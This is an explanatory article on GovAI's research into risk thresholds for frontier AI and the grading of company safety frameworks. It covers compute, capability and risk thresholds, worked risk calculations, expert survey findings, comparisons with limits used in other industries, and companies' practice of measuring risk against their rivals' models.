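# GovAI's research on risk thresholds and on grading frontier AI safety frameworks

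## Safety frameworks and the three kinds of threshold

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's written policy for keeping severe risks from its most advanced AI models at an acceptable level. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and most of its large American competitors now have one.

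The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation, published two papers on what these policies should achieve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses whether a company should define the point at which a model becomes too dangerous by the amount of risk or by what the model can do. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way for governments, academics and civil society to grade a whole framework from A to F.

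GovAI dates its founding to 2018, when Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford, set it up within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung co-wrote both papers. Schuett, a lawyer by training, leads GovAI's risk management team and regularly advises AI companies and governments. He has published as Jonas Freund since late 2025, and GovAI's *Jonas Freund* profile lists both 2024 papers. Anderljung is GovAI's director of policy and research and, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* profile, served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Leonie Koessler led the paper on thresholds, and Jide Alaga led the one on grading. Alaga later joined the policy staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and that first proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023.

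### What a framework contains

According to Alaga and colleagues, a framework usually has four parts: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons illustrates all four.

In risk identification, the company works out how its models could lead to a catastrophe. It describes the threats that concern it and the dangerous capabilities that could enable them. Anthropic's list of capabilities, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), included the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.

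Risk assessment means gathering evidence about whether a model has such a capability. Companies do this mostly through model evaluations, which test what a model can do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic ran trials of how helpful novices found the model. Evaluators often try to establish what a person could achieve with the model but not without it, though Alaga and colleagues judged in 2024 that efforts to connect test results to real-world abilities were still at an early stage.

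Risk mitigation covers the safeguards the company will have in place at each level of capability. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarised Anthropic's safeguards in November 2025. Once a model crossed the CBRN line just described, Anthropic had to make it robust against persistent attempts at misuse. It also had to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run, against most attackers. Frameworks usually also include red lines, points at which the company must stop training or deploying a system until it has found a way to make it safe.

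Risk governance is how a company makes sure it keeps these commitments. A company may commit to monitoring its own compliance, having people attack its evaluations to find flaws, or telling outsiders about the results. Anthropic kept a more specific list of worrying CBRN capabilities and shared it only with selected organisations, including a government AI safety institute.

This structure doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and Alaga and colleagues point out that no universal standard exists, so each developer decides for itself. Definitions of "catastrophic" also vary. Alaga and colleagues use the word for harm of at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and admit that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. A Californian law on frontier AI, passed a year later, uses a much lower cutoff of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more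 than $1 billion in damage to property.

### How frameworks spread

After Anthropic, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, published its own framework in July 2024. Only these three and Anthropic's existed when Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric.

The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 turned safety frameworks from a practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and those without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each signatory promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Companies could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates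 of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other risk factors, so a signatory could meet the commitment without estimating how likely its model was to harm anyone.

Four more companies signed later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a survey of the evidence for governments, also gave the number as "at least 12" and noted that companies had announced over half of them that year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, still covered twelve companies after its revision in March 2026.

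Totals can differ by one or two because it is not always clear what counts as a safety framework. METR's index page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leaves out IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices without writing a policy for severe risks, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The page also lists six signatories that had published no framework, including the French company Mistral. By the summer of 2026, five of the nine leading developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published frameworks, but Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had not.

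Companies often revise their safety frameworks. In 2025, several added sections on harmful manipulation and on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The policy has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

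For some companies, a framework is no longer voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the act as the first set of frontier safety and transparency requirements in the United States. The framework must cover the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The EU's code of practice similarly has its signatories define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, with estimates of risk as an optional addition. Both texts therefore make capability thresholds the minimum, which partly answers the question Koessler and colleagues had raised.

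### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which a company has to take additional measures. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each measures, and assign each a different use.

A compute threshold is defined by the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can measure this amount easily and forecast it early in development. It gives some indication of danger because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. The standard example is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

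A model that crosses the threshold is not necessarily dangerous, and the Act does not forbid its release. Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute in roughly this way. They consider it "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, good enough as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but too crude to decide whether a company may go ahead.

Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds are. Each one is a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that can help people with basic training build weapons. Capabilities matter because many of them can be used for both good and harm. A model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help terrorists find new toxins. Capabilities are harder to measure than computation but much easier to measure than risk, since a company can test a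 model in-house. Koessler and colleagues therefore make them the main trigger for safeguards, including fast responses such as a pause. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in 2025, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia.

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a model's capabilities are only one factor in it. If a model can help build a weapon, the resulting harm also depends on how many people want to build one, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well prepared society is for an attempt. When these factors are unknown, the same test score is consistent with a large or a small risk.

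A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, and it must specify both a harm and a likelihood. Under US aviation guidance, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points, but they leave both amounts blank.

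A risk threshold is in theory the ideal test of whether a model needs more safeguards, because it measures what people care about, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probabilities involved. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

### Why a label or a number is not enough

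The terms are easy to confuse, partly because companies have used them loosely. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds". Koessler and colleagues suppose that OpenAI chose this name because the limits were meant to keep risk acceptable. But OpenAI defined them by what a model could do, without specifying the likelihood or severity of harm, so they are capability thresholds under GovAI's definitions. OpenAI changed its vocabulary in the second version of the framework, from April 2025, which has "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds.

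Meta, however, still used the term "risk thresholds" in the version of its framework that METR quoted in December 2025, and defined them by how much a model would help someone carry out a threat scenario. GovAI's own usage is not entirely consistent either. Alaga and colleagues write that frameworks typically set "risk thresholds" for each category of threat, which is true only if the term also covers capability limits.

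Numbers can mislead in the same way. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stands out for the figures in its earlier frameworks. The December 2025 version (xAI, 2025) included two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a system. The first was an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted queries from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The second, for the risk of losing control of a model, was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

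The answer rate is useful, but it measures how often a safeguard fails in a test, not how likely anyone is to be harmed or how bad the harm would be. If a model sits exactly at the limit and each attempt to get a forbidden answer has an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, someone who tries fourteen times has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one answer. (Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration.) Whether the answer matters depends on what it contains and who is asking, and the criterion accounts for neither. The Future of Life Institute made a related complaint about an earlier version with the same two figures, which it said xAI had not tied to any threat scenario or particular safeguard.

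The framework that xAI issued on 30 June 2026 contains neither figure. The company took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). In the new framework, xAI (2026) undertakes to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk, apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is much closer to the language of risk thresholds, but the framework sets no limit. It mentions tiers of risk without defining them and does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

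Koessler and colleagues allow for risk thresholds expressed in words rather than figures, such as a rule to proceed only if the risk is "low", although they note that regulators very rarely use them. But a rule to proceed when the risk is acceptable does not specify how much risk is acceptable, which a threshold is supposed to fix in advance.

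## How risk thresholds would guide company decisions

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways a company can use a risk threshold. It can use the threshold directly, by comparing each model's estimated risk with it before training or releasing the model. Or it can use the threshold indirectly, to work out which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then test its models for those capabilities.

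### The direct and indirect routes

A company can use risk thresholds directly to make decisions, as other industries usually do. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from a planned step, such as releasing a model, and compares the estimate with a limit it set earlier. If the estimate is over the limit, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again until the estimate is within the limit. In the simplest version, it may choose any safeguards that work. It could also attach other consequences to the limit, such as a duty to tell its board or a regulator, or set several limits with a different response at each.

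With the indirect route, the company has less to estimate when it makes a decision. It first sets a risk limit, then builds a risk model, which describes the steps that lead from an AI model's capabilities and other factors to harm. The company uses the risk model to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring risk back under it. That level becomes the capability threshold, and staff then only have to test whether a model has reached it. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to help decide whether power plants in general need new requirements.

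In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies already looked for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, but mostly considered whether the harm was possible, not how likely it was. This can make a capability threshold too strict, because risk also depends on factors other than capability.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most 100 expected deaths a year from one kind of attack. Ten groups attempt the attack each year. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths without the model are therefore 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 a year. This is an average, and in about 99 years out of 100, no attack succeeds and nobody dies.

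In the direct route, the company compares the expected deaths a model would add with the limit. A model that raises the chance of success to 0.15% increases expected deaths from 100 to 150, and the additional 50 are within the limit. A more capable model that raises the chance to 1% adds 900, which is far over the limit. If the company finds safeguards that remove nine tenths of that increase, the model adds 90 and the company can release it.

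On the indirect route, the company finds the chance of success, *p*, at which the added deaths equal 100. Solving 10 × (*p* − 0.001) × 10,000 = 100 gives *p* = 0.002, or 0.2%. The company then sets the capability threshold at the test result that corresponds to a 0.2% chance of success. Finding that test result is hard because a laboratory test doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed.

Now suppose that twenty groups attempt the attack each year instead of ten.

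| Chance of success with the model | Added deaths, ten attempts | Added deaths, twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 50 | 100 |
| 1%, no safeguards | 900 | 1,800 |
| 1%, but safeguards remove nine tenths of the increase | 90 | 180 |

The safeguarded model now adds 180 deaths, so the company can't release it. To get under the limit, the safeguards would have to remove about 94% of the increase. The capability threshold also drops, from 0.2% to 0.15%. Only the number of attackers has changed, with the same models and safeguards, and a company would have difficulty knowing that number.

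The unprotected 1% model gets the same verdict in both columns. A rough estimate can be good enough when it is far from the limit, but not when it is close.

### Arguments for setting a limit

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds. The most basic is that a risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas a harmless model can exceed a compute or capability threshold.

Risk thresholds can also make safety spending more consistent. If a company measures cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, it can hold both to the same standard. Capability thresholds set without risk estimates may allow much more risk in one area than in another. But Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, without setting a risk threshold.

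The limit attaches a consequence to the risk estimate. Without a limit, a company can commission an estimate and then ignore it. A limit also keeps the company from deciding how much risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate, when it has a product to launch and a strong incentive to call the risk acceptable.

The remaining argument is that regulators who set a risk limit don't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which could soon be out of date. Companies then have an incentive to find cheaper and better ones. But regulators have to check each company's risk estimates and may need to produce their own, which takes a lot of expertise.

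### Do limits set in advance prevent motivated reasoning?

Fixing the limit stops a company from moving it, but also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. In the example, a company that estimates 180 added deaths can't argue that 180 is acceptable, but it can lower the estimate by arguing that there are ten attempts a year rather than twenty. Koessler and colleagues list this among the objections to their own proposal, and warn that companies could exploit uncertainty to get the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility".

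They reply that regulators could verify the estimates or require companies to use more assessors, including external ones. A company could also have each assessor estimate only one step of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily skew the overall estimate.

Splitting the work protects the individual estimates, but someone still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to get through one step, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A risk model that includes only one of the three gives 10%, even if every assessor is honest. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that biological risk models can understate risk in this way.

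A company can also reinterpret a limit, especially one expressed in words. In April 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that, read literally, the threshold covered this model and "many models already". Anthropic added that the literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about, and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right, but a company that wanted to avoid the threshold for commercial reasons could write the same thing, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. If the policy stated an acceptable amount of risk, they could at least check the two readings against it.

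So a limit set in advance is useful, but it would be more useful if the company also fixed its main assumptions in advance, such as the number of attackers. The indirect route partly does this, because the company estimates the risk at a given level of capability rather than the risk of a finished product. That weakens the incentive to lowball the estimate, though Koessler and colleagues don't think the incentive disappears.

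### The other objections

The strongest objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, estimates of rare disasters are poor in any field, and researchers don't fully understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues accept all this, but answer that better methods, along with data on near misses and small-scale harm, could help. They also say a company should rely on risk thresholds only to the extent that its estimates are reliable.

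Another objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so its developers can't foresee all its uses and shouldn't have to answer for every one. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this problem, since causing a harm doesn't always make someone liable for it. A regulator can likewise specify which harms count. They think limits are most justified where a single event could do great damage and no downstream company could be held responsible.

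Choosing an acceptable level of risk means making uncomfortable value judgements, including how much a human life is worth. But a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, even if it hasn't said so. Koessler and colleagues see the difficulty of these judgements as a reason to start discussing them early.

### Inform, not determine

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates become more reliable. They want companies to use risk thresholds mainly indirectly, to help set capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Companies would also compare risk estimates directly with the risk thresholds, in case a capability threshold is set at the wrong level or out of date.

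Exceeding the risk limit might trigger further steps rather than automatically block a model's release. The company might have to run more tests, perhaps with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. In the worked example, an estimate of 90 deaths against a limit of 100 would not settle the decision either, because the board would also want to know how certain the figure of ten attempts was.

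The same flexibility applies when a company sets its capability thresholds. The company should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as several independent layers of protection. It may keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax if the capability has large benefits or if it has good reasons to distrust the estimates.

This last permission is reasonable given how poor the estimates are, but it also allows the motivated reasoning that the limit was meant to prevent, because a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate of AI risk. Compulsory notification would help, since the company would have to give its reasons to someone who could refuse.

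### What experts thought in 2024

GovAI, the OECD and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative surveyed experts about thresholds in September and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Most invitations went to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest to other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

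Participants agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment (an average of 1.22), but were less keen on using them to set capability thresholds (0.56). Koessler and colleagues recommend the opposite priority. Participants strongly agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). They were neutral on a strict rule against deploying it (0.00), mainly because estimates are unreliable. They also worried that companies would downplay risks to stay under the threshold (1.44).

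One of the clearer splits was over whether companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Private-sector participants averaged −0.08 and everyone else averaged 0.70. The confidence interval for the difference is 0.36 to 1.20, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The private-sector average indicates indifference rather than opposition, but it suggests that this indirect use of risk thresholds had little support in the sector that would have to carry it out.

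Several limitations of the survey weaken this result. Only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector were in the private sector, which includes more than frontier AI companies. All questions were optional, and only 116 people finished the survey. Schuett and colleagues also warn that some people use "risk threshold" and "capability threshold" interchangeably, and that participants may have differed in how they read the statement about using one to set the other. The survey never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made them seem more desirable. Schuett had also co-written the proposal that some of the statements tested.

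### Have risk estimates improved?

They have improved for ordinary cybercrime, which is common enough to leave data. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report, reviewed 27 earlier estimates of its cost, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. They then used a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending to make their own estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion of this, attacks cost businesses another $200 billion, and additional spending on defence accounts for the rest.

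This gives companies a baseline, like the 100 deaths a year without the model in the worked example. On a baseline of $500 billion, a 20% increase in cybercrime from AI would add $100 billion in damage, and a 0.2% increase would add $1 billion. But the baseline is still very uncertain, and the increase needed to add $100 billion ranges from 10% to 100% across the confidence interval. Lukosiute and colleagues also leave AI's actual effect on cybercrime to future research, and think crime data are too poor to show an incremental rise directly. A company could therefore exceed a damage limit without the statistics showing it.

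Estimating the effect of AI requires a risk model. In a 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. For example, in a network for phishing, the quality of AI-written messages could affect how many people fall for them, which in turn affects the damage. When a new test result or incident report comes in, the network updates the connected probabilities, including the probability that risk has become intolerable. Analysts can also vary one input at a time to see which matters most.

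This would improve on thresholds that depend on words like "meaningful" and treat risk as a yes-or-no matter. But a network still needs numbers, and data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce. Jackson and colleagues would fill the gaps with expert judgement, and they acknowledge that there is no objective dataset to check the results against.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) fill the same gaps by combining panels of human experts with panels simulated by a language model. Their instructions tell the model that it is a "world class expert", that it has been overconfident in the past, and that it shouldn't just use round numbers. This method produces many estimates with little effort, but it adds no new observations of attacks, and unrounded numbers can look more precise than they are.

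Anterola and colleagues tried to combine these elements in July 2026. They wanted a common minimum standard because companies' capability thresholds differ so much. For example, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" risk under its cyber threshold in April 2026 and added safeguards, after the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

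To compare the two approaches, Anterola and colleagues used the same multiplication as in the worked example, with the $500 billion baseline and their own assumptions about the effect of AI. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in damage a year. They used the $1 billion figure in California's law as a reference point, although it applies to a single incident and theirs is an annual total. Reducing the added damage to $1 billion a year would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

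The $68 billion figure is only illustrative, but it is so far above $1 billion that some large errors wouldn't bring it below that level. It would be about $14 billion with a baseline of $100 billion, and about $18 billion if AI-assisted defence cancelled out the whole increase in common crimes such as phishing. Neither calculation tests the assumed effect of AI on more sophisticated attacks.

Anterola and colleagues propose that extra safeguards apply once a model can complete the simulated attack at all, given a fixed computing budget and enough trials to rule out a success rate of zero. They don't use the calculation above to set this threshold, and they say it would stand even if their damage figures changed. The threshold marks a visible jump in capability rather than the point at which risk passes a limit, so they don't take the last step of the indirect route.

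For biological weapons, they couldn't propose a usable threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against, and no existing test meets all their requirements. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed a limit on the speed of progress, set at five times the past trend for at least three months. They calculated that Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the trend.

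GovAI has also moved into this kind of work. Its *Threat Modeling* page lists reports on bioterrorism, computer worms and attacks on the US power grid, all published since December 2025. The power grid report describes a catastrophic attack as a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Even in cybersecurity, then, estimates for the worst cases, which safety frameworks mainly exist to prevent, have to go far beyond the data.

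### Risk estimates in the EU's code of practice

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, have to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk anyway, though they can use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Because the code's risk tiers are based on model capabilities, a signatory's estimates can inform its decision without determining it, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended.

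The code lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the scope of some risks is open to interpretation. It lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk. Lukosiute and colleagues think this could cover an AI-driven increase in smaller attacks as well as single catastrophes. On that reading, a company would have to consider the cumulative cost of cybercrime, even if no single attack came close to its definition of a catastrophe.

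## What level of risk is acceptable, and compared with what

The worked example above used an invented limit of 100 added deaths a year. To set a real one, a company or regulator has to decide which deaths to count, how many are too many, and what situation to compare the model with. Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on these choices, so they looked at how regulators set limits in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the handling of hazardous materials.

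### Which harms count

A risk limit can cover all the deaths a model might cause or only those from one source, such as biological attacks. A narrower limit should be stricter, because each source makes up only part of the total. US rocket launch regulators, for example, used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, slightly more than the old limits added together. An AI company with separate limits for cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control should also add them together. Otherwise it could stay within every limit and still impose more total risk than it meant to accept.

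The limit also has to specify a time period and an area. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies, but a limit on harm within a year would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. US nuclear regulators assess the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the risk to the population within 50 miles. AI companies sell their services worldwide, so a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere.

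Finally, someone has to decide which harms count as caused by the model. At a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. This test would still include many cases in which the model played only a small part, so a regulator might count only direct effects. Deaths in an attack planned with the model would then count, but harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI would not.

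### Limits in other industries

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks much stricter than the limits for nuclear power because it is set per hour, while theirs are set per year. For an aircraft that spends 3,000 hours a year in the air, it comes to about three in a million a year. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

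Regulators have set numerical risk limits in three ways. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. A few, mainly in shipping, weighed costs and benefits systematically. Most seem to have copied other industries or countries, which may be why so many use the same limit, a one-in-a-million chance per year of an individual's death.

They agree much less about accidents that kill many people. The acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator copying an existing limit would therefore have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

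Copying a threshold from another industry also assumes that AI offers similar benefits. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, a competing way to generate electricity, but AI has no obvious alternative to compare it with. Koessler and colleagues think AI's benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry, in which case regulators would have to do the full cost-benefit analysis that most have avoided.

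A risk limit of one in a billion would also do little good if nobody could use the evidence to tell that risk from one in a thousand. OpenAI wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, for its training runs. But it acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

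### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

A technology with larger benefits can justify a looser risk limit, but the benefits are hard to measure. Shipping regulators used company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because a fundamental scientific advance may never appear in a company's revenue.

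The limit could also be set higher because safeguards are expensive. Many regulators avoid this by setting two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below the lower limit doesn't have to be reduced further. Between the two, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. The principle comes from a 1974 British law on workplace health and safety.

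Suppose the limit of 100 added deaths in the worked example were an upper limit of this kind, with a lower limit of 1. With safeguards, the model added 90 deaths, so under a single limit the company could release it without reducing the risk further. Under ALARP, the company would also have to consider a further safeguard that reduced the 90 deaths to 40. If this safeguard cost $10 million a year, the company would pay $200,000 for each death avoided and could hardly call that grossly disproportionate.

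ALARP seems well suited to AI because the ceiling can stay fixed while companies keep adopting better safeguards as they become feasible. Critics say it is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. The vagueness matters more if companies apply the principle to themselves, since a company that dislikes a safeguard can describe its cost as disproportionate.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for harms that are severe and irreversible. Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than about small ones with the same expected toll. The Dutch nuclear industry, for example, limits the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths to 10⁻⁵/N².

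| Deaths | N | Highest acceptable probability per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

Koessler and colleagues write that the acceptable probability falls exponentially, but it falls with the square of the number of deaths, so ten times as many deaths means one hundredth of the probability. If the Dutch cared only about expected deaths, they would divide by N instead of N², and the last column would stay the same.

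Extending the rule to 10,000 deaths, the toll of each attack in the worked example, gives an annual probability limit of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. The example's own limit, about one extra attack per century, is a billion times more lenient. The comparison shows how much the answer depends on whether one enormous disaster is worse than many small accidents, though it doesn't show that the Dutch rule is right for AI.

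### Who should decide

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, because a company gets the revenue from a release while most of the harm, for example from an attack, would fall on people outside the company. The company therefore has a reason to accept more risk than the public would. Regulators also have more legitimacy to make the value judgements involved. They can consult the public and protect particular groups, as the stricter limits for American oil and gas facilities near schools, hospitals and prisons do.

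This argument is convincing, but California and the EU have so far let companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues accept that companies should define limits if regulators don't. Companies that set their own limits also choose what to compare their models with, and that choice can matter as much as the limit.

### The choice of baseline

Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the increase in risk that the model causes. They would express this limit as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The increase has to be measured against a baseline, which could be a world without AI, the models available in a given year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model.

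The unprotected model in the worked example added 900 deaths a year. If a rival has already released one just like it, the company's model still adds 900 deaths compared with a world without AI, which is nine times the limit. But it may add none compared with the current situation, because attackers can already use the rival's model.

The problem gets worse if companies count models they only expect their rivals to release. Two companies could each put the other's planned model in the baseline, conclude that their own adds no risk, and release it. Deaths would rise by 900 a year, and neither company's estimate would include any of them. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could be reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

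Yet they also allow a company to consider whether a competitor is likely to release a similar model soon, as a strategic question separate from the risk estimate. This is consistent with their warning, and more honest than counting the rival's model in the baseline, because the board would still see the figure of 900. But the company might still release the model, and they don't explain how much weight the company should give a rival's plans.

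### Companies that compare themselves with rivals

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 (METR's twelve and one from Shanghai AI Lab) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Their brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, is the first in a planned GovAI series.

The six companies differ a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they might lower their safeguards if a rival crossed a capability threshold without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind might relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta applied its "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model", so, read literally, the second of two equally dangerous models might never reach it. Microsoft and Amazon only compared their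 models with existing tools, which might include other companies' models. That comparison measures what a model adds and is not a plan to weaken safeguards, so fewer than six companies had clearly reserved the right to weaken theirs in response to a rival.

A company that wants to do so has to make three judgements:

1. **The rival's model has crossed the threshold.** This is hard to establish even for a company's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only published results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.
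2. **The rival's safeguards are weaker.** Companies keep some safeguards secret, and different techniques can give equal protection.
3. **Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.** This depends on the type of risk.

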